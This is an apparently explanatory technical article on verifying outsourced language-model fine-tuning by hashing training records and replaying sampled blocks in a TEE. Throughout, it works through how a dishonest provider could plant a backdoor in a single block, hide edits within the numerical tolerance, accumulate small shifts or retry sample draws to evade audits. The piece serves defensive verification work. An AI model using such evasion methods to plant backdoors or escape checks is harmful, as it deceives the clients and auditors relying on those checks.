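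Going from 8 to 16 steps per block on Qwen3-14B cuts the number of checkpoints from two to one and saves 27.5 gigabytes, about the size of one copy of the model. With 8 steps per block, then, checkpoints take up about 55 of the 206.4 gigabytes, and activations and gradients take up the other 151. Comparing the first two Qwen3-14B rows suggests that each extra edge between layers adds about 4 gigabytes, so the ten or so edges inside the model account for only about 40 of the 151 gigabytes.

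Most of the remainder probably comes from the model's final output. Qwen3-14B represents each token with 5,120 numbers between layers, but at the end it calculates a score for every entry in a vocabulary of about 152,000. These scores are about 30 times as large as the activations between layers, and larger blocks don't reduce their size. The formula above treats all edges as equally large, so it would underestimate the storage for a model with a large vocabulary. If the last block included the calculation of the error, the provider might not have to store the scores, since a TEE could recalculate them from the block's input and the client's labels. Jin and colleagues do not report testing this.

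Training with LoRA makes the checkpoints tiny, because the provider stores the frozen base weights once and then saves only the added matrices. The activations and gradients take up as much space as before. On Qwen3-14B, recording a LoRA run with a checkpoint every eight groups of steps added 13% to the training time and took 151.1 gigabytes. Saving one after every group raised these figures to only 14% and 152.2 gigabytes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change raised them from 16% and 114.8 gigabytes to 17% and 117.5 gigabytes. The extra checkpoints are worth this small increase, because the provider then never has to recover missing parameters, which would require determinism.

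AdamW increases the overhead because it keeps two running averages for every parameter, which makes each checkpoint three times as large as with SGD. For Llama-3.1-8B with blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, the extra training time rose from 21% to 33% and storage from 146.2 to 206.6 gigabytes. Jin and colleagues could not train Qwen3-14B with AdamW because their GPUs lacked the memory. If its checkpoints also tripled in size, storage for 2,048 examples would rise from 206.4 to about 316 gigabytes. Since AdamW is a standard choice for fine-tuning language models, a client can treat the SGD figures as the low end of what to expect.

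### A job with 300,000 sample passes

The client in the earlier example of under-training paid for 3 epochs over 100,000 examples, or 300,000 sample passes. This is about 146.5 times as many as Jin and colleagues measured. Scaling up their result for Qwen3-14B with blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps gives 146.5 × 206.4 gigabytes, or about 30 terabytes, of which roughly 8 would be checkpoints and 22 activations and gradients. The training time would rise from about 4.7 to 5.5 hours. These numbers are extrapolations, since Jin and colleagues did not run a job this large.

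The client would receive only tens of megabytes of hashes, but the provider has to keep the 30 terabytes for as long as the client has the right to an audit. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, this storage costs about $600 a month, which could easily exceed the cost of the GPU time for the whole run. The contract should specify who pays and how long the provider keeps the files. It should also count a missing file as a failed check, because otherwise a dishonest provider could delete the blocks it did not want anyone to examine and claim to have lost them.

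The estimate also depends heavily on the length of the examples. Judging from the storage figures and the size of Qwen3-14B's activations, the examples in the experiment averaged only about 100 tokens. Examples of 2,000 tokens would need about 20 times as much space for activations and gradients, bringing the total for the job to roughly 450 terabytes. Training would also take much longer, so storage would grow roughly in line with the computing bill. Still, a provider would be reluctant to keep that much data for every client.

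*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs in scientific research, limits storage by choosing what to check during the run. At the end of each epoch, the trainer publishes a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. A random draw, based on a value that did not exist before the root was published, then selects some segments of the run. The trainer keeps those and deletes the rest, so it never stores more than one epoch plus the segments already drawn. For the 30-terabyte job, this rule would limit storage to about 10 terabytes plus the selected blocks during the run, and to the selected blocks alone afterwards. But if the model began to behave strangely six months after the run, the client probably couldn't examine the steps that explained it, because the trainer would have deleted them.

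### Larger models and many machines

Jin and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters and report no run spread over many machines. The extra training time was lower for Qwen3-14B than for Llama-3.1-8B, which they attribute to hashing taking up a smaller share of the work as models grow. This is encouraging for larger models, but two language models are not enough to establish a trend, and training on a cluster adds its own overhead.

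When several machines train one model, each calculates gradients for its share of the batch, and the cluster adds them. Computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order in which the gradients are added. A provider that wants to recover missing parameters exactly has to fix this order. In Donaghy and colleagues' tests, adding gradients in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as the standard method on two machines and 3.54 times as long on six.

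Donaghy and colleagues trained on six machines with eight GPUs each and recorded a hash of the training state at every step. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step and reduced throughput by 22%, from 217,400 to 169,400 tokens per second. They hashed on the main processor and expect to remove nearly all of this slowdown by moving the work to the GPUs, as AFTUNE does. Even without hashing, their software was about five times slower than optimized PyTorch, a standard training library, mainly because it produces identical results on different kinds of hardware. AFTUNE avoids most of that slowdown by allowing small numerical differences when a TEE repeats the GPU's work.

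A provider using AFTUNE would also have to store far more than hashes. In the Qwen3-14B test, the provider produced 206.4 gigabytes in 134.9 seconds, or about 1.5 gigabytes per second. A cluster that trained the same model 50 times as fast would have to save about 75 gigabytes per second without delaying the GPUs. Large clusters also tend to split individual layers across machines, so the provider would have to assemble the pieces of each boundary state, or hash them separately in an agreed order, before sending the hashes to the client.

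## Replaying part of the run to check it

After training, the client has a list of hashes, and the provider has the values they were computed from. To check a block, the client names it and the provider loads that block's records into a TEE. The TEE then repeats the block's share of the training and compares its results with the records.

The TEE in AFTUNE runs on an ordinary processor, which is far slower than a GPU. When Jin and colleagues ran all the training of ViT-Large inside a TEE, it took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8. Repeating only a small part of the run in the TEE afterwards avoids most of that extra time, and the part is small enough for the TEE's memory. Four of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers take up about 2.8 gigabytes and fit easily into 16 gigabytes of protected memory.

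### The check, step by step

Suppose the client picks layers 5 to 8 over steps 8 to 15. The TEE then does the following:

1. It loads the four layers' parameters and optimizer values from just before step 8, hashes them and looks for the results among the hashes that the client received during training.
2. It loads the recorded activations that entered layer 5 and left layer 8 at step 8, and checks their hashes.
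3. It runs the forward pass through the four layers and compares its output with the recorded output.
4. It loads the recorded gradients at layer 8's output, checks their hash and runs the backward pass. This produces gradients for the parameters and for layer 5's input, and the TEE compares the latter with the record.
5. It runs the optimizer to update the parameters.
6. It repeats items 2 to 5 for the other seven steps, then compares its final parameters and optimizer values with the recorded ones.

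A single wrong hash fails the block. For the numbers it has recalculated, the TEE uses the relative error

$$\frac{\|\hat{y} - y\|_2}{\|y\|_2} \le \tau$$

where $y$ is the recorded tensor, $\hat{y}$ is the recalculated one, $\tau$ is the tolerance, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. If the record contains the numbers 3 and 4 and the TEE gets 3 and 4.01, the relative error is 0.01 / 5 = 0.002.

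Errors in the parameters build up from one step to the next, because the provider records parameters only at the start and end of the block and the TEE has to compute its own for the steps in between. This doesn't happen with activations and gradients, which the TEE takes from the record at every step.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm only checks that each hash appears somewhere in the block's record. A real implementation should also check that the hash is in the right position. Otherwise a provider could give the TEE the values from step 9 twice so that a falsified step 12 is never checked.

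Checking one block of 4 layers and 8 steps took 77.5 seconds for Qwen3-14B and 48.2 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. With AdamW, the Llama-3.1-8B check took 83.0 seconds. Doubling the steps in the Qwen3-14B block raised the time to 122.1 seconds, so larger blocks take less time per step. The check doesn't need a GPU, and several TEEs can check different blocks at once.

### Why the provider's own hashes are useful

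A matching hash shows that the provider hasn't changed a value since sending the hash, but the value could have been false from the beginning. Cloud storage audits avoid this problem because the owner of a file hashes it before uploading it, whereas in AFTUNE the provider being audited computes most of the hashes.

Checking a block therefore supports only a conditional conclusion. If the values that entered the block were correct, so were the values that left it. For layers 5 to 8 over steps 8 to 15, those incoming values have three sources:

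- layers 1 to 4 produced the activations over the same steps;
- layers 9 to 12 produced the gradients over the same steps;
- layers 5 to 8 produced the starting parameters over steps 0 to 7.

The client can check these three blocks too, but the same question then arises about their neighbours. The chain ends at values that the provider could not choose during the run: the base model's weights, which have to match the published hash, and the inputs and labels, which the client hashed itself.

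Layers 1 to 4 depend on layers 5 to 8 for gradients, and layers 5 to 8 depend on layers 1 to 4 for activations, but the reasoning is not circular because the individual values are computed in a definite order. The parameters before step 8 and the client's inputs determine the forward pass, one layer after another. The model's output and the client's labels determine the error, which determines the gradients from the last layer back to the first. The gradients then determine the parameters before step 9. If every block passes, an auditor can follow this order from the first step to the last and conclude that every recorded value is correct to within the tolerance.

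### A bad block that nobody checks

Clients will usually check only a sample of the blocks. Jin and colleagues concede that if the sample misses a false block, the damage has already happened. The hashes in that block then become a starting point for checking the blocks after it. If the provider recorded false parameters at the end of step 15, an audit of steps 16 to 23 starts from those parameters and passes as long as the provider trained honestly from there.

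Jin and colleagues argue that AFTUNE still gives the same guarantees as an audit of cloud storage. The comparison is fair for the chance of finding a bad block, but the harm from missing one is different, because losing one piece of a stored file leaves the other pieces intact, while a bad block in a training run alters the parameters that every later step builds on.

On a 40-layer model, the 18,750-step job from the previous section has 10 × 2,344 = 23,440 blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps. The provider could plant a backdoor by editing layers 5 to 8 at the end of step 15, then train honestly for the remaining 18,734 steps. Only one block would be false. The other 23,439 would pass, the hash of the final weights would be genuine, and the finished model might still contain the backdoor. The honest training would perhaps weaken it, so an attacker would do better to make the edit near the end.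 Either way, the client's protection depends on the chance of checking the false block.

### Why honest results differ

The order in which a computer adds numbers affects the result because it rounds after every addition. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format and round at the end, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

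A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split it differently. A CPU may add the numbers in yet another order. Donaghy and colleagues describe two other reasons results can differ between machines. Some machines calculate $a \times b + c$ in one instruction and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default.

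*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* compared training runs on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU. Runs on the same kind gave identical models, but runs on different kinds gave different models, even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. The gap between their weights widened as training went on. AFTUNE compares results from an NVIDIA GPU with results from an Intel processor, so its check has to allow for small differences even when the provider is honest.

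### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance $\tau$ must be large enough for honest providers to pass the check but small enough for dishonest ones to fail. Jin and colleagues say that it should depend on the number format and the acceptable error, but they don't prescribe a value. To find out how much error occurs in honest training, they repeated training in bfloat16 with different block sizes and measured the parameter error in the worst layer. The error was small for every block size but grew with both the number of layers and the number of steps. Larger blocks therefore reduce the overhead of recording but require a looser tolerance, so a contract has to set $\tau$ for a particular block size and number format.

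Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, compared two ways of choosing tolerances for checking a model's answers. One is to calculate the largest rounding error that the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow for each operation. The other is to measure how much results actually differ across several kinds of GPU. For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded up to 2.4% of the time under the calculated tolerances. Under the measured tolerances, no attacks succeeded and there were no false alarms, even when Yao and colleagues made those tolerances three times looser.

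Measuring honest errors looks like the better method for training too. TAO is mainly for models with public weights, so outsiders can repeat the measurements. But only the provider can run a proprietary model, and it could add noise to its GPU results during the measurements to get a looser tolerance. An independent laboratory could instead measure the errors on an open-weight model of similar size and design, using the same GPU, TEE and software. The contract could then set $\tau$ at a small multiple of the largest honest error.

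The tolerance also has to be small compared with the change that training makes. Fine-tuning often changes the weights very little. If eight honest steps change them by less than $\tau$, a provider could record the old parameters as the new ones and pass. It would still have to run the forward and backward passes to produce the other records, so it would save little money, but the client would get an untrained model. A TEE could catch this by also dividing the error by the size of the update:

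$$\frac{\|\hat{\theta}_{\text{end}} - \theta_{\text{end}}\|_2}{\|\hat{\theta}_{\text{end}} - \theta_{\text{start}}\|_2}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ are the recorded parameters and $\hat{\theta}_{\text{end}}$ is the TEE's result. If the provider skipped the update, $\theta_{\text{end}}$ equals $\theta_{\text{start}}$ and the ratio is exactly 1.

This concern applies to Jin and colleagues' experiments. They trained the language models with SGD at a learning rate of 0.00001, so each step changes a weight by 0.00001 times its gradient. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The gradient would have to exceed about 6 to change such a weight, and gradients for single weights are normally far smaller. Unless the software kept a more precise copy of the weights, most weights probably never changed. Some of the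 close agreement between the GPU and the TEE could then come from weights that neither changed. A test with AdamW and float32 weights would be more informative.

### Attacks that try to stay within the tolerance

A provider could try to hide a harmful change by keeping it smaller than the tolerance. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest parameter changes that would plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer to a chosen input. They made the attacker's task easy by letting the attack alter every parameter at once and requiring it to work on only one sample. The changes needed were still orders of magnitude larger than the errors from honest recomputation.

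They also tried two published backdoor methods, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, on Llama-3.1-8B with blocks of 2 layers and 8 steps. Each method edited four layers in two blocks. In both blocks, the results deviated so far from the clean values that a client who checked either block would have detected the attack.

These tests are good evidence that a provider can't hide a crude edit inside the tolerance, but weaker evidence about attacks in general. Jin and colleagues call the changes they found a lower bound because a practical attack has to work on many samples. But their search only shows that a change of a certain size is enough, and a better search might find a smaller one. BadEdit and Concept-ROT are older than AFTUNE, so their designers had no reason to keep the edits below its tolerance. A provider might also want something subtler than a backdoor, such as a slight preference for one company's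 products across many answers, which could require a different kind of change.

An earlier method, proof of learning (2021), gives another reason for caution. The trainer saves its weights at intervals, and a verifier repeats some of the training and accepts the saved weights if they are close enough to its own. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* notes that other researchers later showed how to forge such proofs by exploiting the allowance for numerical error. AFTUNE leaves a forger less freedom because the base model and the data are fixed beforehand and the provider must send hashes during the run, but nobody has proved that this is enough to prevent forgery.

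### Small changes that add up

Each check starts from the recorded parameters, so it measures only the deviation within its own block. A provider could shift the parameters by slightly less than $\tau$ in every block, always in the same direction. After $n$ blocks, the total shift could approach $n\tau$, and every block would pass even if the auditor checked them all.

Jin and colleagues' runs had 128 steps, or 16 groups of 8, which limits the total shift to about $16\tau$. If $\tau$ is close to the honest error, that is probably too small for their attacks, which needed changes orders of magnitude larger than that error. The 18,750-step job has 2,344 groups, so the total could reach about $2{,}344\tau$, which could be enough for an attack that needs a thousand times the tolerance. The real total would probably be lower, because honest training between the shifts might undo part of them,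 but the attack tests don't rule out this strategy.

Yao and colleagues found that when a model produced an answer, small deviations in each operation did not naturally build up into a wrong result. However, a long training run gives an attacker thousands of opportunities to push the same weights, while a single answer gives only one pass through the layers.

An auditor could look for this pattern by having the TEE add up the differences from many blocks. Ordinary rounding errors should point in largely unrelated directions, so their sum over $n$ groups should grow roughly with $\sqrt{n}$ (about 48 for 2,344 groups), while the sum of deliberate shifts in one direction would grow with $n$. Part of the normal difference between a GPU and an ordinary processor may also point in a consistent direction, so the auditor would first have to measure it on honest runs. AFTUNE does not include this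 test.

### Rebuilding a missing checkpoint

The TEE can accept small differences in its own results because it has both the recorded and the recalculated numbers and can measure how far apart they are. When the provider rebuilds a checkpoint it never saved, only the hash of the original parameters remains, so the rebuilt parameters must match exactly.

Replaying part of a run on the same kind of GPU may not reproduce the original results. *CertiSum* (2026) explains that systems that depend on a fixed order of additions give different results when the work is divided differently among GPUs. An honest provider that trained a model on eight GPUs and rebuilt a checkpoint on four could therefore fail an audit. *CertiSum* proposes making the sums exact, so that their order no longer matters, and does this for a four-bit training format. Until such methods are common, the provider should record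 how it divided the work and divide it the same way in the replay.

Exact repetition is practical for at least some large developers. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. It also cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed when GPU code keeps the order of additions fixed during inference.

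### Doing without a tolerance

If the GPU and the TEE produced identical results, the auditor could compare hashes throughout, and a provider would have no error tolerance to exploit. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that runs standard neural network operations in the same order on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B with it, so an auditor can demand an exact match even on a home computer. However, their roughly fivefold slowdown would put off most commercial providers. *CertiSum* adds that *Verde*'s approach assumes consistent rounding, which very low-precision formats lack.

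*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method that requires less computation. The trainer calculates in a 64-bit format and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences between GPUs. Occasionally a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice where necessary. The method gave identical results for every pairing of the three GPU types, on an image model with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2 with 117 million. Auditors had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the GPT-2 rounding records took up about 20 megabytes per step.

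Even this leaves the trainer a little freedom. If $n$ values fall close to a midpoint, the trainer can choose which way to round each one, and so choose among up to $2^n$ slightly different models. All of these models come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can't use this freedom to insert a backdoor of its choice.

The auditor in that scheme repeats the whole run and so checks every step. If the final results differ, the auditor and the trainer compare hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For 18,750 steps, about 15 comparisons are enough to find the step where their results first differ. The auditor needs the weights to do this, so for a proprietary model the scheme works only if the provider trusts the auditor with them.

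## Deciding how much of the run to check

The example job has 23,440 blocks, and a provider that edits the weights once may make only one of them false. Checking every block would take hundreds of hours of TEE time. A client that checks only a sample needs to know how likely the sample is to include a false block.

### The chance of finding a false block

Suppose a run has $N$ blocks, of which $k$ are false, and the client picks $m$ different blocks at random. The first pick misses the false blocks with probability $(N-k)/N$. If it does, $N-1$ blocks remain, including all the false ones, so the second pick misses with probability $(N-k-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. The client fails only if every pick misses, so the probability of detection is

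$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - \frac{N-k}{N}\cdot\frac{N-k-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-k-m+1}{N-m+1} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

If 2 of 10 blocks are false, a client that checks 3 misses both with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, so it catches the provider about 53% of the time.

A simpler formula uses the sampling rate $r = m/N$, the share of all blocks that the client checks. Each false block escapes with probability $1-r$. If there are few false blocks in a long run, their escapes are almost independent, so

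$$P_{\text{detect}} \approx 1-(1-r)^k$$

For the ten-block example this gives $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$. The approximation is close even for fairly short runs. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for checking LoRA fine-tuning, gives the example of an auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps. The exact chance of detection is 5.0% with one bad step, 22.8% with five and 40.9% with ten. The approximation gives 5.0%, 22.6% and 40.1%.

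When a provider falsifies a large share of the run, the number of blocks checked matters much more than the sampling rate. In an example from Jin and colleagues, 100 of a run's 1,000 blocks are false. Checking 10 blocks catches the provider about 65% of the time, because each pick has a one-in-ten chance of hitting a false block. *SciCheck* calculates that 29 checks catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated, however long the run is. For Qwen3-14B, checking 29 blocks would take about 37 minutes of TEE time.

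A single false block is much harder to find. The chance of catching it is exactly $r$, so a client that wants the same chance on a run ten times as long has to check ten times as many blocks.

### How many blocks each kind of misconduct falsifies

Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for several kinds of misconduct on Llama-3.1-8B. If the provider skips half the steps, a client that checks 5% of the blocks catches it 99.3% of the time. If the provider changes 10% of the parameters in one step, a client using 4-layer blocks catches it only 50% of the time, even after checking half the run.

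The gap follows from the formula. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a run of 128 steps in blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. Skipping half the steps makes 64 blocks false, and checking 7 blocks (5%, rounded up) catches this 99.3% of the time. A change to a tenth of the parameters affects only about three layers, which fit inside one block. With 2-layer blocks, the same change would falsify at least two blocks, and checking half the run would catch it about 75% of the time. Smaller blocks make concentrated edits easier to catch, but they require recording more data.

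A client that mainly fears poisoned data can concentrate on the input blocks, which contain the model's first layers. Jin and colleagues report a detection rate of 97.8% for this strategy at a checking rate of 10%. But if two input blocks are false and the client checks 10% of the input blocks, it catches the provider only $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the time. To reach 97.8%, it would have to check about 85% of them.

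The 10% is most likely a share of all 128 blocks in the run, which is about 13 blocks. Checking 13 of the run's 16 input blocks catches two false ones 97.5% of the time, which is close to the printed figure but does not match it exactly. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic. A client that budgeted for checking only one input block in ten would expect to catch nearly every attack but would miss four out of five.

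Input-only checks also have a weakness that the formula doesn't capture. A provider that expects them can run the client's real examples through layers 1 to 4, so that the input blocks pass, and then feed layers 5 to 8 the activations from poisoned examples. The false blocks are then in layers 5 to 8, which the client doesn't check. The client would also miss altered labels, because they enter at the output end of the model. A client should therefore keep its strategy secret and also check some randomly chosen blocks from the rest of the model.

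### Time and budget for the example job

At 77.5 seconds per block, checking the whole example job would take about 505 TEE-hours. Checking 1%, or 234 blocks, would take about 5 TEE-hours. The table shows what the client gains from these checks, assuming that every check of a false block fails.

| Misconduct | False blocks | Chance that a 1% check detects it | Blocks to check for a 90% chance | TEE-hours for a 90% chance |
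|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one group of layers once | 1 | 1% | 21,096 | 454 |
| Editing two groups of layers once | 2 | 2% | about 16,000 | 345 |
| Swapping in another model of the same design partway | 10 | 10% | about 4,800 | 104 |
| Skipping 10 groups of 8 steps | 100 | 63% | about 530 | 11 |
| Skipping half the steps | 11,720 | almost 100% | 4 | 0.1 |

For two false blocks, a 90% chance of detection requires a sampling rate of about 68%, since $1 - \sqrt{0.1} = 0.684$. In the third row, the provider replaces the whole model between two steps and then trains the replacement honestly, so only the ten blocks that span the swap are false.

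The client can rule out some kinds of misconduct with little computation by always checking certain blocks. Checking the ten blocks of the first eight steps takes 13 minutes and shows whether the run began from the published base model. Checking every input block takes about 50 TEE-hours. This is 10% of the full check because this model has ten groups of layers. Neither check would find an edit to layers 5 to 8 halfway through the run.

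With 100 TEEs in parallel, the full check would take about five hours, roughly as long as the training. Rebuilding missing checkpoints for a 1% sample would take the provider's GPUs up to 1.8 extra hours.

With 16 steps per block instead of 8, a full check takes about 398 TEE-hours, though the tolerance has to be looser. With LoRA, a block of 4 layers and 8 steps takes 41.1 seconds, which brings the full check down to about 268 TEE-hours.

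All these times come from examples of about 100 tokens. With examples of 2,000 tokens, each check would probably take around 20 times as long. A full check would then need about 10,000 TEE-hours, and a 1% sample would need about 100.

### Checking some blocks more often than others

An edit near the end of the run is more likely to survive in the finished model, so a client may want to check late blocks more often. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns the verification of privacy-preserving training, gives the formula for this case. If the client checks block $t$ with probability $p_t$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of false blocks, then

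$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - \prod_{t \in \mathcal{F}} (1 - p_t)$$

Suppose the client in the example job can check at most 5% of the run, or 1,172 blocks. It could check all 500 blocks in the last 400 steps and spread the remaining 672 checks over the rest of the run. It would then be sure to check any edit in those last steps, but its chance of finding a single earlier edit would fall from 5% to 2.9%. A provider that knew this would make its edit earlier. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* keeps the checking probabilities hidden for this reason. If the provider can find out the rates and has no preference about where to attack, the client does best to check every part of the run at the same rate.

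Xia and colleagues instead use the training record to choose the sample. At each step, the provider reports the model's error and the size of the weight update, and commits to both. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers are, then draws about 80% of its sample from the top 15% of steps and the rest from the remaining steps.

The results depended on the kind of misconduct. On 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five steps. The top 15% of steps contained three of those five in each of three runs, and the auditor needed to select 19 steps for a 90% chance of including a bad one, compared with 74 in a random sample. When the researchers skipped five weight updates instead, the top 15% contained one of the fifteen skipped updates across three runs. In two of those runs the auditor needed 92 steps, more than with a random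 sample.

Xia and colleagues also timed complete audits of a smaller model. Guided sampling reduced the time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. They chose each sample size knowing which steps were bad, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A dishonest provider can also report ordinary-looking numbers for its bad steps, and the auditor would discover this only if they happened to replay those steps. Guided sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for mistakes and careless cheating, but a client shouldn't rely on it against a provider that knows the ranking rule.

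Unlike AFTUNE's clients, their auditor can also come across bad steps it didn't select, because it sees the weights and replays every step between the last checkpoint and the selected step. With 10 of 200 steps selected, five bad steps and checkpoints five steps apart, this raised the chance of covering a bad step from 22.8% to 55.0%. In AFTUNE, the provider rebuilds missing checkpoints outside the TEE, so if it edited the weights during the original run, it can repeat the edit during the rebuild.

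### When a check can miss a false block

The calculations so far assume that a false block always fails its check. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) drops that assumption for a similar sampling problem, inspecting satellites for nuclear warheads. If an inspection detects a warhead with probability $\kappa$, the chance of missing all $k$ warheads is approximately $(1-\kappa r)^k$ when the sampling rate $r$ is small. With ten false blocks and a 10% sampling rate, the chance of catching the provider is 65% if a check always detects a false block, and 40% if it detects one only half the time.

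For a training run, $\kappa$ depends mostly on the attack. If the provider keeps a change within the tolerance, $\kappa$ is zero, and checking more blocks doesn't help. Doing part of the work honestly can have the same effect. *SciCheck* reports a forged run that passed even though the verifier selected the segment where training stopped. The trainer had computed the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, below the limit of 0.65.

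### Drawing the sample after the commitments

A provider that knows in advance which blocks the client will check can train those honestly and cheat on the rest. The client must therefore keep its sample secret until it has received every hash that the sample could cover. A client that does this and chooses its blocks at random on its own computer is protected.

Others, such as a regulator, may want proof that the choice was random, because the client could have told the provider which blocks it would check. One solution is to derive the sample from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new unpredictable number at regular intervals. In Xia and colleagues' design, the provider first commits to the record of the whole run with a single hash. The auditor acknowledges this hash, takes the first beacon value published afterwards, and hashes the two together to get the seed for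 the sample. Their prototype for language models used local random numbers instead of a beacon.

Using the record's hash alone as the seed would be unsafe. The provider could change an unimportant random number in the record, calculate the new sample, and repeat this until the sample missed its false blocks. If each sample had a 90% chance of catching the provider, this would take about ten attempts on average. The beacon prevents this only if the provider can't submit several records and pick one after seeing the beacon's value.

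Hidden retries make cheating harder to detect even when the draw is perfectly random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) shows that if each attempt is detected with probability $p$ and the cheat can secretly make $g$ attempts, the probability of detection falls to $p^g$. A 90% chance of detection becomes 35% after ten attempts. A fine-tuning provider might get a second attempt by claiming a hardware fault and restarting the job when the client selects a false block. The contract should number each run at the start and require an audit of any run that the provider abandons after the draw.

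This problem is most likely to arise if the client draws samples during training. Jin and colleagues suggest that the provider could send the hashes for each completed stage, wait for the client to choose blocks from that stage, and delete the rest. This saves storage, and the provider still sends each stage's hashes before it learns the sample, but it also finds out early whether its edit has escaped detection. They also suggest that the provider could keep only the hashes and, when the client asks for an audit, repeat the entire training run and record only the blocks the client has chosen. For the example job, that would avoid storing about 30 terabytes of files but take roughly another five hours of GPU time. The provider learns the sample before the second run, but that run still has to match the hashes from the first.

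If the client is worried about a backdoor, the audit also needs to finish before the client starts using the model, because finding the backdoor later doesn't undo the harm it has already done.

### Deterrence and the attacker who needs one success

Jin and colleagues argue that a small sample can do more than the detection rate suggests. The provider has to decide whether to cheat without knowing which blocks the client will check, and being caught once could permanently destroy its clients' trust. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* expresses the trade-off as a formula. If a provider gains $G$ by getting away with misconduct and loses $R$ if caught, cheating doesn't pay on average when $(1-p)G \le pR$, or

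$$p \ge \frac{G}{G+R}$$

At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 9 times the gain, and at 5% it has to be at least 19 times.

This works well against a provider that wants to save money. Falsifying one block saves little work, so the provider has to falsify many, and each one raises its risk of being caught. To avoid 1% of the work in the example job, it would have to falsify about 234 blocks, and a 1% check would catch it around 90% of the time. A penalty of one-ninth of the gain would then be enough to remove the incentive. The gain is a few minutes of GPU time, and any provider would lose more than that if the client left.

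A contract can specify the penalty. In *OVIG*, the provider pays a deposit before training and loses its fee and some or all of the deposit if any selected interval fails its check. The terms can make cheating unprofitable if the audit catches cheats more often than it wrongly rejects honest providers. Xia and colleagues note that deterrence depends on enforceable penalties, but they did not test such a scheme.

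The chance of catching a provider also grows with each audited run it tampers with. If it edits two blocks in each of 100 clients' models and every client checks 1% of its run, there is about an 87% chance that at least one client will notice. The others benefit only if that client tells them.

Random checks are much less likely to catch someone who plants a single backdoor in one important client's model. Only one block needs to be false, so checking 1% of blocks has a 1% chance of catching it. To deter this attacker, the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain. For a backdoor worth $10 million, that is $990 million, which no malicious employee could pay. A provider acting on a government's orders might not care about losing customers. Even if the client finds the false block, the provider can blame a faulty GPU, an excuse that would be much less believable for thousands of false blocks.

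Further audits of the same run don't raise the chance of detection much. Ten 1% samples with no blocks in common are equivalent to one 10% sample, so they have a 10% chance of finding the edit. Audits of other runs don't help if the attacker never tries again.

A client with reason to fear an attack that needs only one false block has to check most of the run. Checking enough blocks for a 90% chance of finding the false one takes 454 TEE-hours, and checking all of them takes only 51 more. At an assumed price of $1 per TEE-hour, the full check would cost about $505, less than the estimated $600 a month for storing the run's records.

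## Checking fine-tuning by proof or by planted test data

Replaying a sample of blocks can miss a false block, and the client has to trust the maker of the TEE to believe the result. A zero-knowledge proof would solve both problems, because it would cover every training step and anyone could check it with ordinary software. But producing the proof takes far longer than the training.

### How to check a calculation without repeating it

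Most proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a huge prime, for example one of 254 bits. Model weights are fractions, so the provider multiplies each one by a fixed number, such as 65,536, and rounds the result. A weight of 0.02 becomes 1,311. The order of additions then doesn't affect the result, so the check can require an exact match.

The verifier saves work because two different polynomials of degree $D$ are equal at no more than $D$ points. For example, $x^2$ and $3x-2$ are equal only at 1 and 2, so comparing them at a random point out of $2^{254}$ will almost certainly show that they differ. The prover turns the matrices in a calculation into polynomials that satisfy an equation exactly when every entry of the matrix product is correct. The verifier picks the random points only after the prover has committed to the polynomials.

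Language models also use functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials. For these, the prover uses a public table of correct input-output pairs and shows that every pair in its calculation is in the table. Suppose the table contains the values 1, 2 and 3, and the prover's secret values are 2, 2 and 3. The prover commits to how often it used each entry (0, 2 and 1 times), the verifier picks a random number $\beta$, and the prover shows that

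$$\frac{1}{\beta+2}+\frac{1}{\beta+2}+\frac{1}{\beta+3}=\frac{0}{\beta+1}+\frac{2}{\beta+2}+\frac{1}{\beta+3}$$

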